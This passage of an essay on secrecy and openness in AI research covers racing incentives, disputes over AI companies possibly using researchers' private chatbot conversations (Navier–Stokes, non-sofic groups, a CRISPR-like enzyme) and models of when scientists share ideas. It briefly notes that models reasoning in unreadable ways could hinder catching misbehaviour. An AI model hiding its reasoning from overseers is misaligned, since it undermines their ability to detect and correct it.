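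The second part concerns racing. According to the paper, better algorithms are the main advantage AI companies have over one another. If every competitor sees a new method immediately, the advantage disappears, and so does much of the reason to rush. The paper's example is models that reason in ways people can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps them catch misbehaviour, but each company has reason to explore the unreadable kind in case a rival does so first. Under total transparency, a company would see a rival's attempt at once and could wait.

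However, a company with more chips than its rivals would still gain more from a shared method and could use it sooner. Full publication therefore weakens the race but doesn't end it. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports the claim that full publication weakens the race, but only if every lab publishes everything.

The plan's most likely gap is early-stage ideas. It would expose what happens inside large data centres, but not what a researcher writes in a notebook or tries on a few chips at home. Companies would have a reason to develop ideas privately for as long as possible and reveal them only for the final test.

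### The case for restricting what researchers tell each other

One critic of the plan would prefer to close the AI companies and ban the funding and training of AI researchers. Until that is politically possible, the critic would welcome almost any limit on researchers' ability to share discoveries. The critic estimates a 98% chance that humans will go extinct or lose real control over the future if the field continues as it has. On that view, better-informed regulation hardly helps, because the research itself is the danger.

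The critic also doubts that more information would change minds. Many people understood the danger 20 years ago, and most who dismissed it did so because they thought AI could never become as capable as it now is. If the progress since then hasn't persuaded them, published experiments probably won't.

One of the plan's authors replied that restricting researchers' speech would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. The author was willing to consider stricter rules if there were political support and a way to limit the harm. The author also described halting large-scale research as a serious proposal, possibly better than the plan's own.

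The two sides mostly disagree about whether AI research can continue safely at all. Someone who thinks it can will want as many people as possible to check it, but that checking is of little use to someone who is nearly certain it can't. The critic does concede one drawback of secrecy. If the United States kept discoveries from other countries, those countries would have reason to invest more in their own research.

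The critic wants rules that restrict the big companies but spare a few theoretical alignment researchers, whose work needs little computing power. Limits on computing power could do that, but limits on speech would restrict both groups. Neither kind of limit would work well for the faster training method, which an alignment researcher found on a single workstation and which the big companies would want. A general ban on discussing AI discoveries would also be far broader than anything Mark and Scher think a US court would uphold.

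### Would anyone still produce useful ideas?

If nobody can profit from keeping a method secret, fewer people may look for new methods. Under the plan, this effect is desirable for methods that only make AI more capable, but it could also discourage work on ideas that make AI both more capable and safer.

Some companies would still have an incentive to develop new methods. Suppose a method takes $20 million to develop and cuts training costs by 10%. A company that spends $2 billion a year on training would save $200 million in the first year, even if all its rivals used the method too. One that spends $100 million would save only $10 million, so it would do better to wait for another company to develop the method. Total transparency could therefore leave more of the research to the largest companies, although it is meant to prevent concentration of power.

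Work on safety methods might suffer less, because secrecy now does little to reward the people who develop them. A technique that makes a model more honest may bring in some customers, but much of its benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Many researchers work on such techniques with grant funding or for credit. A public log would help them prove who had an idea first, but it would also make it easier for others to scoop them.

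Patents reward people for disclosing an invention by giving them exclusive use of it for a limited time. They would be a weak reward here, because American courts often reject patents on abstract methods and a covert project would ignore them. A government that wanted openness without losing the ideas could pay for them directly, with grants before the work and prizes after other teams had confirmed the results. It could pay more for methods that make AI safer than for those that only make it cheaper, though officials would first have to work out which kind something like the faster training method was.

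## Unpublished ideas given to AI systems

An access list names the people who know an idea, but it can easily omit the company whose chatbot helped develop it. A researcher who pastes an unpublished method into a chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it, and that company may be working on the same problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an offer of free access to the company's best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, and presents ten results that the company's own AI had produced on open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published 722 more mathematics papers in October 2026, written by an unreleased model.

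If the company then announces something close to the researcher's idea, the chat is an obvious suspect, but there are other explanations.

### How an idea could reach a rival result

The company may have trained a model on the conversation. Training can make a model more likely to try a certain approach, even if the model never repeats any of the text. Company records could show that the conversation was in the training data of the model that produced the result, but not that it affected the result. The best evidence an outsider could hope to find is a rival result that copies something peculiar to the private notes, such as a mistake or unusual notation. To rule out training, the company would have to show that it had excluded the conversation or finalized the training data before the conversation took place.

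People working for an AI company may read unpublished ideas given to its chatbot. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to a 404 Media report summarised in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details, but admits that the filter can miss some.

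The chance that a contractor reads any particular conversation is small. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, out of a billion held daily. If someone has 1,000 conversations about an idea, there is about a 5% chance that a contractor sees at least one of them, and the contractor would still have to recognise that the idea was valuable. An employee or an AI agent searching for one researcher's chats would be a greater threat. A complete log of who and what had opened the account's data would show whether this had happened, if somebody outside the company could check the log.

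A rumour can reach the company without anyone using the chats. An employee may hear that a problem has been solved or that a direction is promising, and the company may then devote enormous computing power to it. The dated instructions to its AI agents would show whether this happened. If the work started before the rumour, the rumour can't have prompted it. If the first instructions name an unusual approach, somebody probably knew more than just that the problem could be solved.

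The company may also have found the idea independently. Scientific American describes two teams, both helped by the same AI system, that submitted papers with the same result three hours and 18 minutes apart, before either paper was public. Two people who ask the same model similar questions may get the same suggestion without either taking anything from the other. Drafts and prompts that show the result developing before any contact would support independent discovery, but conclusive proof would require ruling out every other source of the idea.

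### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup. The official problem allows four kinds of answer, labelled A to D. In C and D, a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

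Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for about a year on blowup in related equations. They described it as a personal project that involved neither employer. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. In August they found a blowup under a smooth applied force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They were still making the AI-written proof readable when OpenAI started work.

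| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair have results and will post them shortly |
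| 5 September | OpenAI's agents prove blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer, and its researchers speak to Buckmaster twice |
| 8 September | The pair publish their results, and OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster asked OpenAI's researchers whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. They told him the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. The choice of a forced flow also made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

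OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data (data without names or account details) from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

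A day later, OpenAI issued a much stronger denial. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, and OpenAI mentioned only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

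The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the facts that would settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *A Modest Proposal*, wants the company to publicly document its agents, training data, prompts and dates.

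The forced route could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, so some of them would have tried a forced flow without a tip. The approach was also in print. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says the proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on the same line of work. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, although its researcher Sébastien Bubeck described the Navier–Stokes method as similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Two groups starting from the same papers could easily reach similar methods.

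OpenAI has confirmed only one route, the rumour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one like it. It is less clear what else OpenAI had heard. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to the company. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had followed a path partly because of rumours about a promising strategy, but he called it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's chats. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, which collects these posts, doesn't show how Bryan knew this.

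The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to leave Alpöge off a paper and, when Buckmaster said he would go public, asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck says the paper was a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof and he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author on it. He also says he never tried to remove Alpöge from the pair's work. Bubeck apologised for the career remark. No independent body has tested either account.

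### The second complaint

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, raised a separate complaint about an earlier OpenAI result. In August the company announced that its Astra model had constructed the first non-sofic group. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetries, and a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate each finite part of it arbitrarily well. Mathematicians had been trying to determine whether every group is sofic for about 27 years.

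Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing closely related mathematics with ChatGPT, including extensions of Thom's published work with Gábor Kun. Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether the model had been trained on those conversations or could access them while working on the proof. One of them, Mark Sellke, replied, "that did not happen." Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom now considers this answer misleading because it seems to cover only direct access to the chats. OpenAI's later admission about de-identified data in the Navier–Stokes case made him doubt that the company could have so firmly ruled out the chats' use in training.

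He had switched off training on 29 June, but that did not settle what had happened to his earlier chats. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* also quotes him arguing that de-identification may remove a name but leaves the mathematical idea intact. This is the strongest part of the complaint, because removing names protects a patient whose medical details end up in a training set but not someone whose secret is the content itself.

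Thom was surprised that the model used his approach when most specialists thought another one more promising. How strongly this suggests that the chats influenced the proof depends on whether his approach was public. Suppose there is a 5% chance of influence before anyone sees the proof, and that an influenced model would use Thom's approach 90% of the time. If an uninfluenced model would use it 20% of the time, seeing it in the proof raises the probability of influence to about 19%. If the approach had never been published and an uninfluenced model would use it only 1% of the time, the probability would rise to about 83%.

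The basic approach was already in print. OpenAI had acknowledged that the proof relied heavily on Thom and Kun's published work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. If the proof contained details found only in the private chats, that would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI had used them. Thom does not claim he can prove this. He wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, which it had not done by 10 September.

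### The Copenhagen case

A dispute began the same month over Anthropic's announcement that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

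Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. This is mainly a complaint that Anthropic gave its AI too much credit for the discovery. Anthropic replied that Claude is not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to a *New York Times* story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

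If both parts of this reply are accurate, the chats were not used for training and the people who ran the project did not read them. But Anthropic has confirmed that people review some conversations from users who switch that setting on, and a hint passed on in conversation would leave no trace in the transcripts. Independent discovery is still quite plausible, because groups that search similar DNA databases for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one. The agents' instructions and search records would show how they came to look where they did, which would also test Mestre's suspicion about human guidance.

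### Tao's warning about rumours

Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a wider lesson from the Navier–Stokes dispute. He wrote that even "the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. He added that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions at all, which would reverse centuries of open science (quoted in Willison, 2026).

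On 3 September, Tao had used the same equations to illustrate the concern that a company could solve a famous problem in private and add almost nothing to mathematics, because researchers learn most from the methods they develop on the way. OpenAI's agents were already working on the equations at the time, and Tao knew of no significant progress. Tao also imagined how work on the gaps between prime numbers would have gone if today's AI companies had existed in 2005. In that scenario, Yitang Zhang, who made the breakthrough in 2013, remains an adjunct lecturer, and James Maynard, who improved on it, leaves the field.

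If OpenAI's account is right, better privacy terms would not have prevented the race over Navier–Stokes. Such terms govern what a company does with the data on its servers, and a company can act on gossip without that data. The gossip needn't be accurate. The most widely read version was that Anthropic had solved Navier–Stokes, when two people working privately had solved a neighbouring problem. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and found that nobody spreading it at OpenAI could point to a source outside the company. It was enough that the problem seemed within reach of current models. Gidney made the same point about Google's secret circuits, where knowing that a solution existed made it easier to find.

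If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Willison estimates that the same output would cost $15 million at public prices. Few early-stage ideas would attract that much money. But along the way, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force in about 50 hours. That is under 1% as many agent-hours, and a rumour about a more ordinary idea could easily justify an effort of that size.

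Tao has suggested that mathematicians may need to declare some classes of problems off limits to automated solvers. Every company with a capable model would have to agree, and a company that heard a rival was close to solving one of these problems would be tempted to break the agreement first.

### What the data terms promise

Terms differ mainly by type of account. Those below are OpenAI's, except that the last row describes zero-retention agreements in general.

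| Account | What the company promises | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT or Codex, default settings | It may train on the content | Training, and reading by contractors |
| Personal, with training switched off | It will not train on new conversations | Use of earlier conversations |
| Business accounts and the API, through which software connects to the models | It will not train on the content unless the customer opts in | Storage for a time, and access by staff for other reasons |
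| Zero retention | It will not store the content after answering | A breach of the promise, or a leak while the system is answering |

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the training defaults. *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that opting out does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible for training (second row). This is the most important limit for someone who has just become worried, so a researcher should change the setting before first discussing an idea with the system.

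Zero retention is the strongest of these promises, because a company can't later train on or hand over text it no longer has. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations, including ones users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements. Companies mostly offer such agreements to approved business customers, so an independent researcher may not be able to get one. Researchers who do get one should keep their own copies, because the company will have no record to support them in a dispute about who had an idea first.

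Users can verify very little of this. They can check a setting, download their conversations and read a contract, but they can't search the company's systems to see what happened to a particular session. *your data never left your computer* (2026) calls this an imbalance of information built into the technology, whatever the company's ethics. A business contract lets the customer sue the company, but misuse would be as hard to prove as it is under a nondisclosure agreement.

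Europeans have slightly more protection. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who may receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. The ruling could force companies to be clearer about human reviewers. It would help less with Thom's main concern, because data-protection law covers information about people and may not cover a mathematical idea with no name attached.

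A system that runs inside a trusted execution environment could give users a report from the hardware showing which program received their text. The simplest arrangement a user can check is a model running on their own computer, disconnected from any network.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Mathematicians had begun to organise before these disputes. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published on 2 June 2026, grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A group of 16 researchers spent eight months writing it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*.

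Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes a declaration that asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work properly, and calls for all papers to go through peer review. The declaration also calls for regulation of the AI industry, and for legal resources and public funding to put universities on a more equal footing with companies. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write it, considers the call for AI companies to follow its principles the most crucial part, because these companies use mathematicians' work to develop AI without consent.

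Crediting earlier work would help people such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas were already public. It would help much less with an unpublished idea in a chat, since a company can't credit a source if it doesn't know its model learned from it. Disclosure would help more if it covered prompts, dates and the origin of training data, which is roughly what Thom and Woit want. However, the declaration is voluntary, and companies with the most to hide have the least reason to comply. A journal or prize committee could require such records before recognizing a result, but that would have little effect on a company that announces results on its own website and doesn't intend to claim the prize.

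### Asking a chatbot about the training method

The lone researcher should not paste the faster training method into a commercial chatbot. They could lose credit for the method, but the main danger is that it would speed up capability research, and the chatbot's operator may be one of the few organisations able to use it at full scale immediately. If the researcher uses a personal account with default settings, the operator could train on the conversation without breaking any promise.

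A model that runs on the researcher's own workstation is the safer choice. Freely downloadable models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but this researcher, unlike most, can use the method to train a small model that can match a much larger commercial one.

A researcher can safely ask a commercial system to explain a statistical test or fix code that loads data, as long as the code doesn't contain the new step. But a long series of individually harmless questions from one account can reveal what the project is about. Literature searches are particularly risky, because asking whether anyone has tried a certain change discloses the change. The researcher can instead download a few thousand papers on training methods and have a local model search them.

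If the researcher has already discussed the method with a chatbot, they should save a copy of the conversation, opt out of having their chats used for training, and delete the original, although other copies may remain. They should then publish a timestamped commitment to their notes and add the chatbot's provider to the access list, with the date and the terms of the account. They should also be careful when talking to friends, because merely mentioning that a small change makes models generalise much faster could start a rumour, even though it reveals nothing about the method.

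## Whether people still share when access is restricted

The researcher with the faster training method has several reasons to say nothing. A vetted reader may leak the method, a chatbot's operator may train on it, and a careless hint may start a rumour. If most people in that position keep quiet, there will be few ideas for access rules to govern. It is hard to tell how much of this silence is caused by restrictions, partly because researchers kept most early ideas to themselves anyway.

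### How little early work researchers shared anyway

The best figures come from *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields about whether, when and why they disclosed results before publication. About two-thirds did, but only about 6% disclosed ideas at the conceptual stage, before they were sure the results were valid, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*. About 40% disclosed after they were sure of the results but before submitting a manuscript, so most of what these researchers shared early was nearly finished.

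Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag* reports that computer scientists were the least open group, with 43% disclosing results before publication, compared with 56% of engineers and 78% of mathematicians. Marie Thursby, who co-authored the survey, suggested that researchers in some fields worry less because their work needs such powerful equipment that nobody else could publish first. That reason would not apply to a training method that runs on one workstation.

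The most common reason for sharing was to get feedback. Researchers also wanted credit and collaborators, and some hoped to draw other people into their field or to deter them from working on exactly the same problem. Those who shared least were the most worried about being scooped. Differences in researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercial value were related to 70% of the variation between fields. This is only an association, so it doesn't show that a laboratory could make its staff more open by changing its rules.

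About 6% of the 7,103 academics surveyed shared early, which limits how much early sharing a restriction can prevent. If a new rule stopped half of those who shared early, about 213 people would no longer do so. The loss to research could still be large if many others built on what those people disclosed. The survey counted people rather than ideas, and it did not cover company staff.

Since 2018, it has become routine for machine-learning researchers to post finished papers online before peer review, so 43% probably understates how open they are at that late stage. The number of preprints is a poor measure of whether they share early ideas, because AI-written papers like OpenAI's can multiply while people tell each other less. Companies such as Google DeepMind have also tightened their publication rules. AI agents can now turn a hint into a result within days, so Tao's warning that researchers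 may stop sharing promising directions is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

### Two sharing games

*Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) presents an economic model of when competing researchers would share. The model is a game in which the first person to solve a problem wins the whole prize. In the simpler version, one researcher asks another for unpublished data or materials.

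Suppose two equally matched researchers compete for a prize worth 100, and what each knows is worth 15 to the other. If both share or both withhold, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one shares, that person's chance falls to 30% and the other's rises to 70%. The table shows one researcher's expected payoff, using these invented numbers.

| | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
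| Share | 65 | 30 |
| Withhold | 85 | 50 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each person gets 20 more by withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get 50 each, although they would each get 65 if both shared.

Repeated exchanges can give researchers a reason to share. A researcher who refuses to share today gains 20 but loses the other's help, worth 15, in every later exchange. Sharing can last if both expect at least 1.33 further exchanges on average. If the prize doubles to 200, they have to expect at least 2.67, so sharing a more valuable idea requires a longer expected relationship. Someone about to change employers or leave the field has less reason to share.

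Public sharing, for example at a conference, works differently because nobody knows about the result until its author presents it. *Sharing Among Competing Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) models this as a version of its game in which the presenter hopes for feedback and credit, but somebody in the audience may have solved the missing part of the problem. If that person wins the prize, they must either acknowledge the presenter and give up some of the credit, or stay silent and risk exposure by someone who saw both pieces of work.

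Suppose the presenter solved a share s of the problem, the prize is W, and exposure would damage the winner's reputation by an amount equivalent to K. The winner then does better to acknowledge the presenter if the chance of exposure is above sW/(W + K). If the presenter solved 30% of the problem and K equals W, this threshold is 15%. If each witness has a 5% chance of noticing and speaking up, the chance of exposure is 14% with three witnesses, slightly too low to make acknowledgment the better choice, and 19% with four, which is high enough.

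A researcher who shows a secret idea to one reader usually has no witnesses, so they get no credit and will share only if the feedback is valuable enough on its own. An access list and a timestamped commitment can partly replace witnesses because they record who had the idea and who saw it. These records help only if the reader publishes something to compare with the idea, so they don't help when a company uses it privately.

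Haeussler and colleagues tested their predictions on 1,173 bioscientists at public institutions in Britain and Germany. Those in more competitive fields, and those who thought patents mattered for their reputation, were less willing both to answer a colleague's request and to present early results openly. Researchers without tenure were less willing to answer requests. People in larger laboratories were more willing to answer requests but less willing to present early results openly, perhaps because they already had enough colleagues to ask for comments. A large AI company may have little to gain from outside feedback for the same reason.

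The answers describe attitudes, which may differ from behaviour. Age also made no clear difference, although the theory predicts that people near retirement share less. Only 6% of the sample were over 60, so this was a weak test of that prediction.

### A rule for deciding whom to tell

The games suggest that sharing an idea is worthwhile when the feedback and credit are worth more than the added chance of being scooped multiplied by the loss from being scooped. The values below are assumptions, on a scale where an author who is scooped loses 60.

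| Who reads the idea | Feedback + credit | Chance of scooping × loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | Share |
| Ten vetted readers | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | Share |
| Ten vetted readers, including a rival able to finish first | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | Withhold |

Who reads an idea can matter more than how many people read it. The third row assumes a higher chance of scooping than the first because a rival in a small private group is sure to read the idea, and few others could confirm who wrote it first. The same rival could read a public post but might miss it, and everyone could see who wrote it first.

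An author often doesn't know whether a group includes such a rival. With these numbers, sharing with the ten readers is worthwhile only if the chance that one of them is a rival is below about 9.5%. Asking readers to declare their outside interests therefore protects the idea and makes its author more willing to submit it.

The second row shows that people can still have reason to share when access is restricted, because restriction reduces the risk as well as the reward. But the readers' feedback has to be valuable enough. If it were worth 1 instead of 4, the author would gain 2 and risk 3, and would be better off not sharing. The people who doubted that the private alignment hub would help them were in effect valuing its feedback at close to zero.

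The chance of scooping also depends on how many people could use the idea. In interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, biologists in crowded fields such as animal research said they felt pressure to withhold or share selectively. One researcher in a less crowded field thought most basic science was different because "there are only a handful of people who can follow that anyway". The same may be true of an obscure result in alignment theory, but many people could use a faster way to train any model.

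### What scooping costs

People who use this rule may badly overestimate the danger. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and must deposit their results in a shared database before they publish. The database hides each result for two to six months, so they could find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same work without seeing each other's results.

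The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but it still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse. They put the chance of losing such a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was actually about 3%, and thought that losing would reduce their citations by 59%. Multiplying the chance of losing by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16%, compared with an actual loss of about 0.6%. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they’re probably not".

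Better information could therefore persuade some people to share, but not everyone. If the loss in the table were 21 instead of 60, the author would still have reason to withhold the idea from a group with a capable rival, because the expected loss (0.4 × 21 = 8.4) would exceed the 5 that the readers offer. Hill and Stein's 3% is the chance that another team independently finishes first, so it doesn't measure the chance that a competitor does so after hearing the idea.

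There is less evidence on disclosure itself. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, in which about 2% of respondents said they had lost priority or their choice of journal because they posted a preprint. This is reassuring, but preprints are finished papers with a public date, and the researchers most afraid of being scooped had probably never posted one.

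Losing a race to publish also hurts some researchers more than others. An obscure laboratory that loses to a well-known one gets 35% of the citations, while a well-known laboratory that loses to an obscure one gets 54%. After losing a race, scientists new to the field receive 34% fewer citations to their later work, and veterans receive 16% fewer. A lone researcher therefore has more reason than the average scientist to worry about losing an idea to a famous AI company.

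The 21% figure may be far too low for an early-stage AI idea. The losing biologists had finished their work and could still publish it, and a second measurement of a protein is a useful check on the first. Someone with an untested idea may have nothing to publish once another team completes it. But teams that lost before depositing their results did recover something by widening their projects and building on the winner's findings. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit their results than teams that lost after depositing, and used the extra time for this work.

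Competition also affects the quality of what people eventually share. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) presents a model in which the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worst. It also reports evidence of this rushing in structural biology. Keeping an AI idea secret doesn't remove the pressure to rush, because its author can't see whether anyone else is close. A timestamped commitment might relieve some of that pressure while the author finishes checking the work.

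### Secrecy as cover for risky projects

Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy can also help research, by producing discoveries that an open organisation would never attempt. They examine secretive American security agencies, which developed many radical technologies even though their staff often can't discuss their work with colleagues. They attribute this to secrecy, which lets researchers test ideas that their managers would have refused to approve.

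Their model has a researcher and a manager, and works as follows:

1. The researcher has an idea that could turn out to be very useful or harmful. Neither person knows which.
2. The researcher can drop it, ask the manager to approve a small trial, or run the trial in secret.
3. A trial has a political cost, such as a scandal over wasted money or mistreated people. Whoever authorises the trial bears the full cost, and the other person bears a fraction of it.
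4. The trial provides evidence about the idea and may also improve it.
5. If the evidence is good, the manager can approve the project. The manager then bears the full political cost of using it, and the researcher bears the fraction.

Suppose a trial has a 30% chance of success, and a successful project is worth 100 to both the researcher and the manager. Running the trial costs 20, approving the project costs 60, and whoever didn't make a given decision bears a fifth of its cost. A manager asked to approve the trial expects 0.3 × (100 − 60) = 12, which is less than the trial's cost of 20, and refuses. The researcher would bear only 12 of the cost of approving the project, and so expects 0.3 × (100 − 12) = 26.4. This exceeds the trial's cost, so the researcher runs it in secret.

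The manager gains from this too. The trial costs the manager only 4 if somebody else authorised it, which leaves an expected gain of 8. A manager who investigated would have to stop the project and would gain nothing. Joseph and Poznansky show that such a manager may choose not to investigate even when investigating is free and would reveal everything. The manager and the employee have identical costs and want the same outcome, so the secrecy doesn't depend on the employee being disloyal.

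The model predicts that researchers will abandon more ideas after secret trials than after open ones, because secret trials start with less promising ideas. It also predicts that some of the ideas that survive secret trials will be unusually important. Joseph and Poznansky describe two situations that lead to secret trials. In one, the trial is fairly uncontroversial, but nobody can tell whether the idea will be useful or harmful. In the other, the idea looks very valuable, but testing it would be scandalous.

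A Cold War case illustrates each route. CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, had supporters in the Air Force, but many people doubted that satellites would work. The Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, knew that Congress was watching the budget and that he would be blamed for waste. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) offered a way to fund the project secretly. The second case, MKULTRA, was the CIA's attempt to control minds. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb broad authority to experiment but did not know the controversial details. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge.

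Two selected cases can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it leads to a success like the satellite rather than an atrocity. The model also includes only the researcher's and manager's gains and losses. The people Gottlieb drugged had no say in the trial, and neither would the public if a laboratory secretly tested a dangerous AI system. A manager's refusal may be the only protection outsiders have when they would bear most of the harm.

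Joseph and Poznansky's argument also concerns a different kind of secrecy from Conjecture's. Conjecture's coordinator knew about every project, so no team could hide a trial from the person in charge. MIRI's claim that researchers think more freely when they don't have to consider publication is closer to Joseph and Poznansky's argument, but like Conjecture's policy, it is about keeping ideas from outsiders. An organisation can protect odd ideas from early ridicule and still require someone outside the team to know what the team is testing. That would preserve much of the benefit in a case like CORONA, where the main fear was embarrassment, and would make a programme like MKULTRA harder to hide.

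An AI idea that someone can try on one workstation also needs less secrecy, because its author can run the first trial without asking a manager for money. This kind of secrecy matters more for large experiments, which most need a safety review.

### What compulsory secrecy did to American inventors

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25 of those filed. It lifted most of the orders together in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this sudden end to compare what happened to firms and inventions that the orders had affected to different degrees.

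Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. The effect was strongest among firms that weren't part of the government's war research, and large firms were less affected. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, and Gross found signs that inventions that would have built on those patents were never made. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), based on an earlier version of this research, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have stayed secret for five years longer.

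The policy did keep sensitive technology secret. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until after the war. Gross therefore describes a trade-off, because the secrecy also prevented some later invention.

The secrecy orders were more restrictive than an AI organisation's access list. They delayed the inventor's patent and could prevent the firm from selling the invention, so Gross's results combine the effects of secrecy with those of lost income. By contrast, an author who joins a restricted project can usually keep developing the idea. The orders are more like a government forbidding a company to use or publish its own method. Such a government should expect people to move to subjects where they can keep their results. It may want them to leave pure capability research, but some would also leave work that serves alignment.

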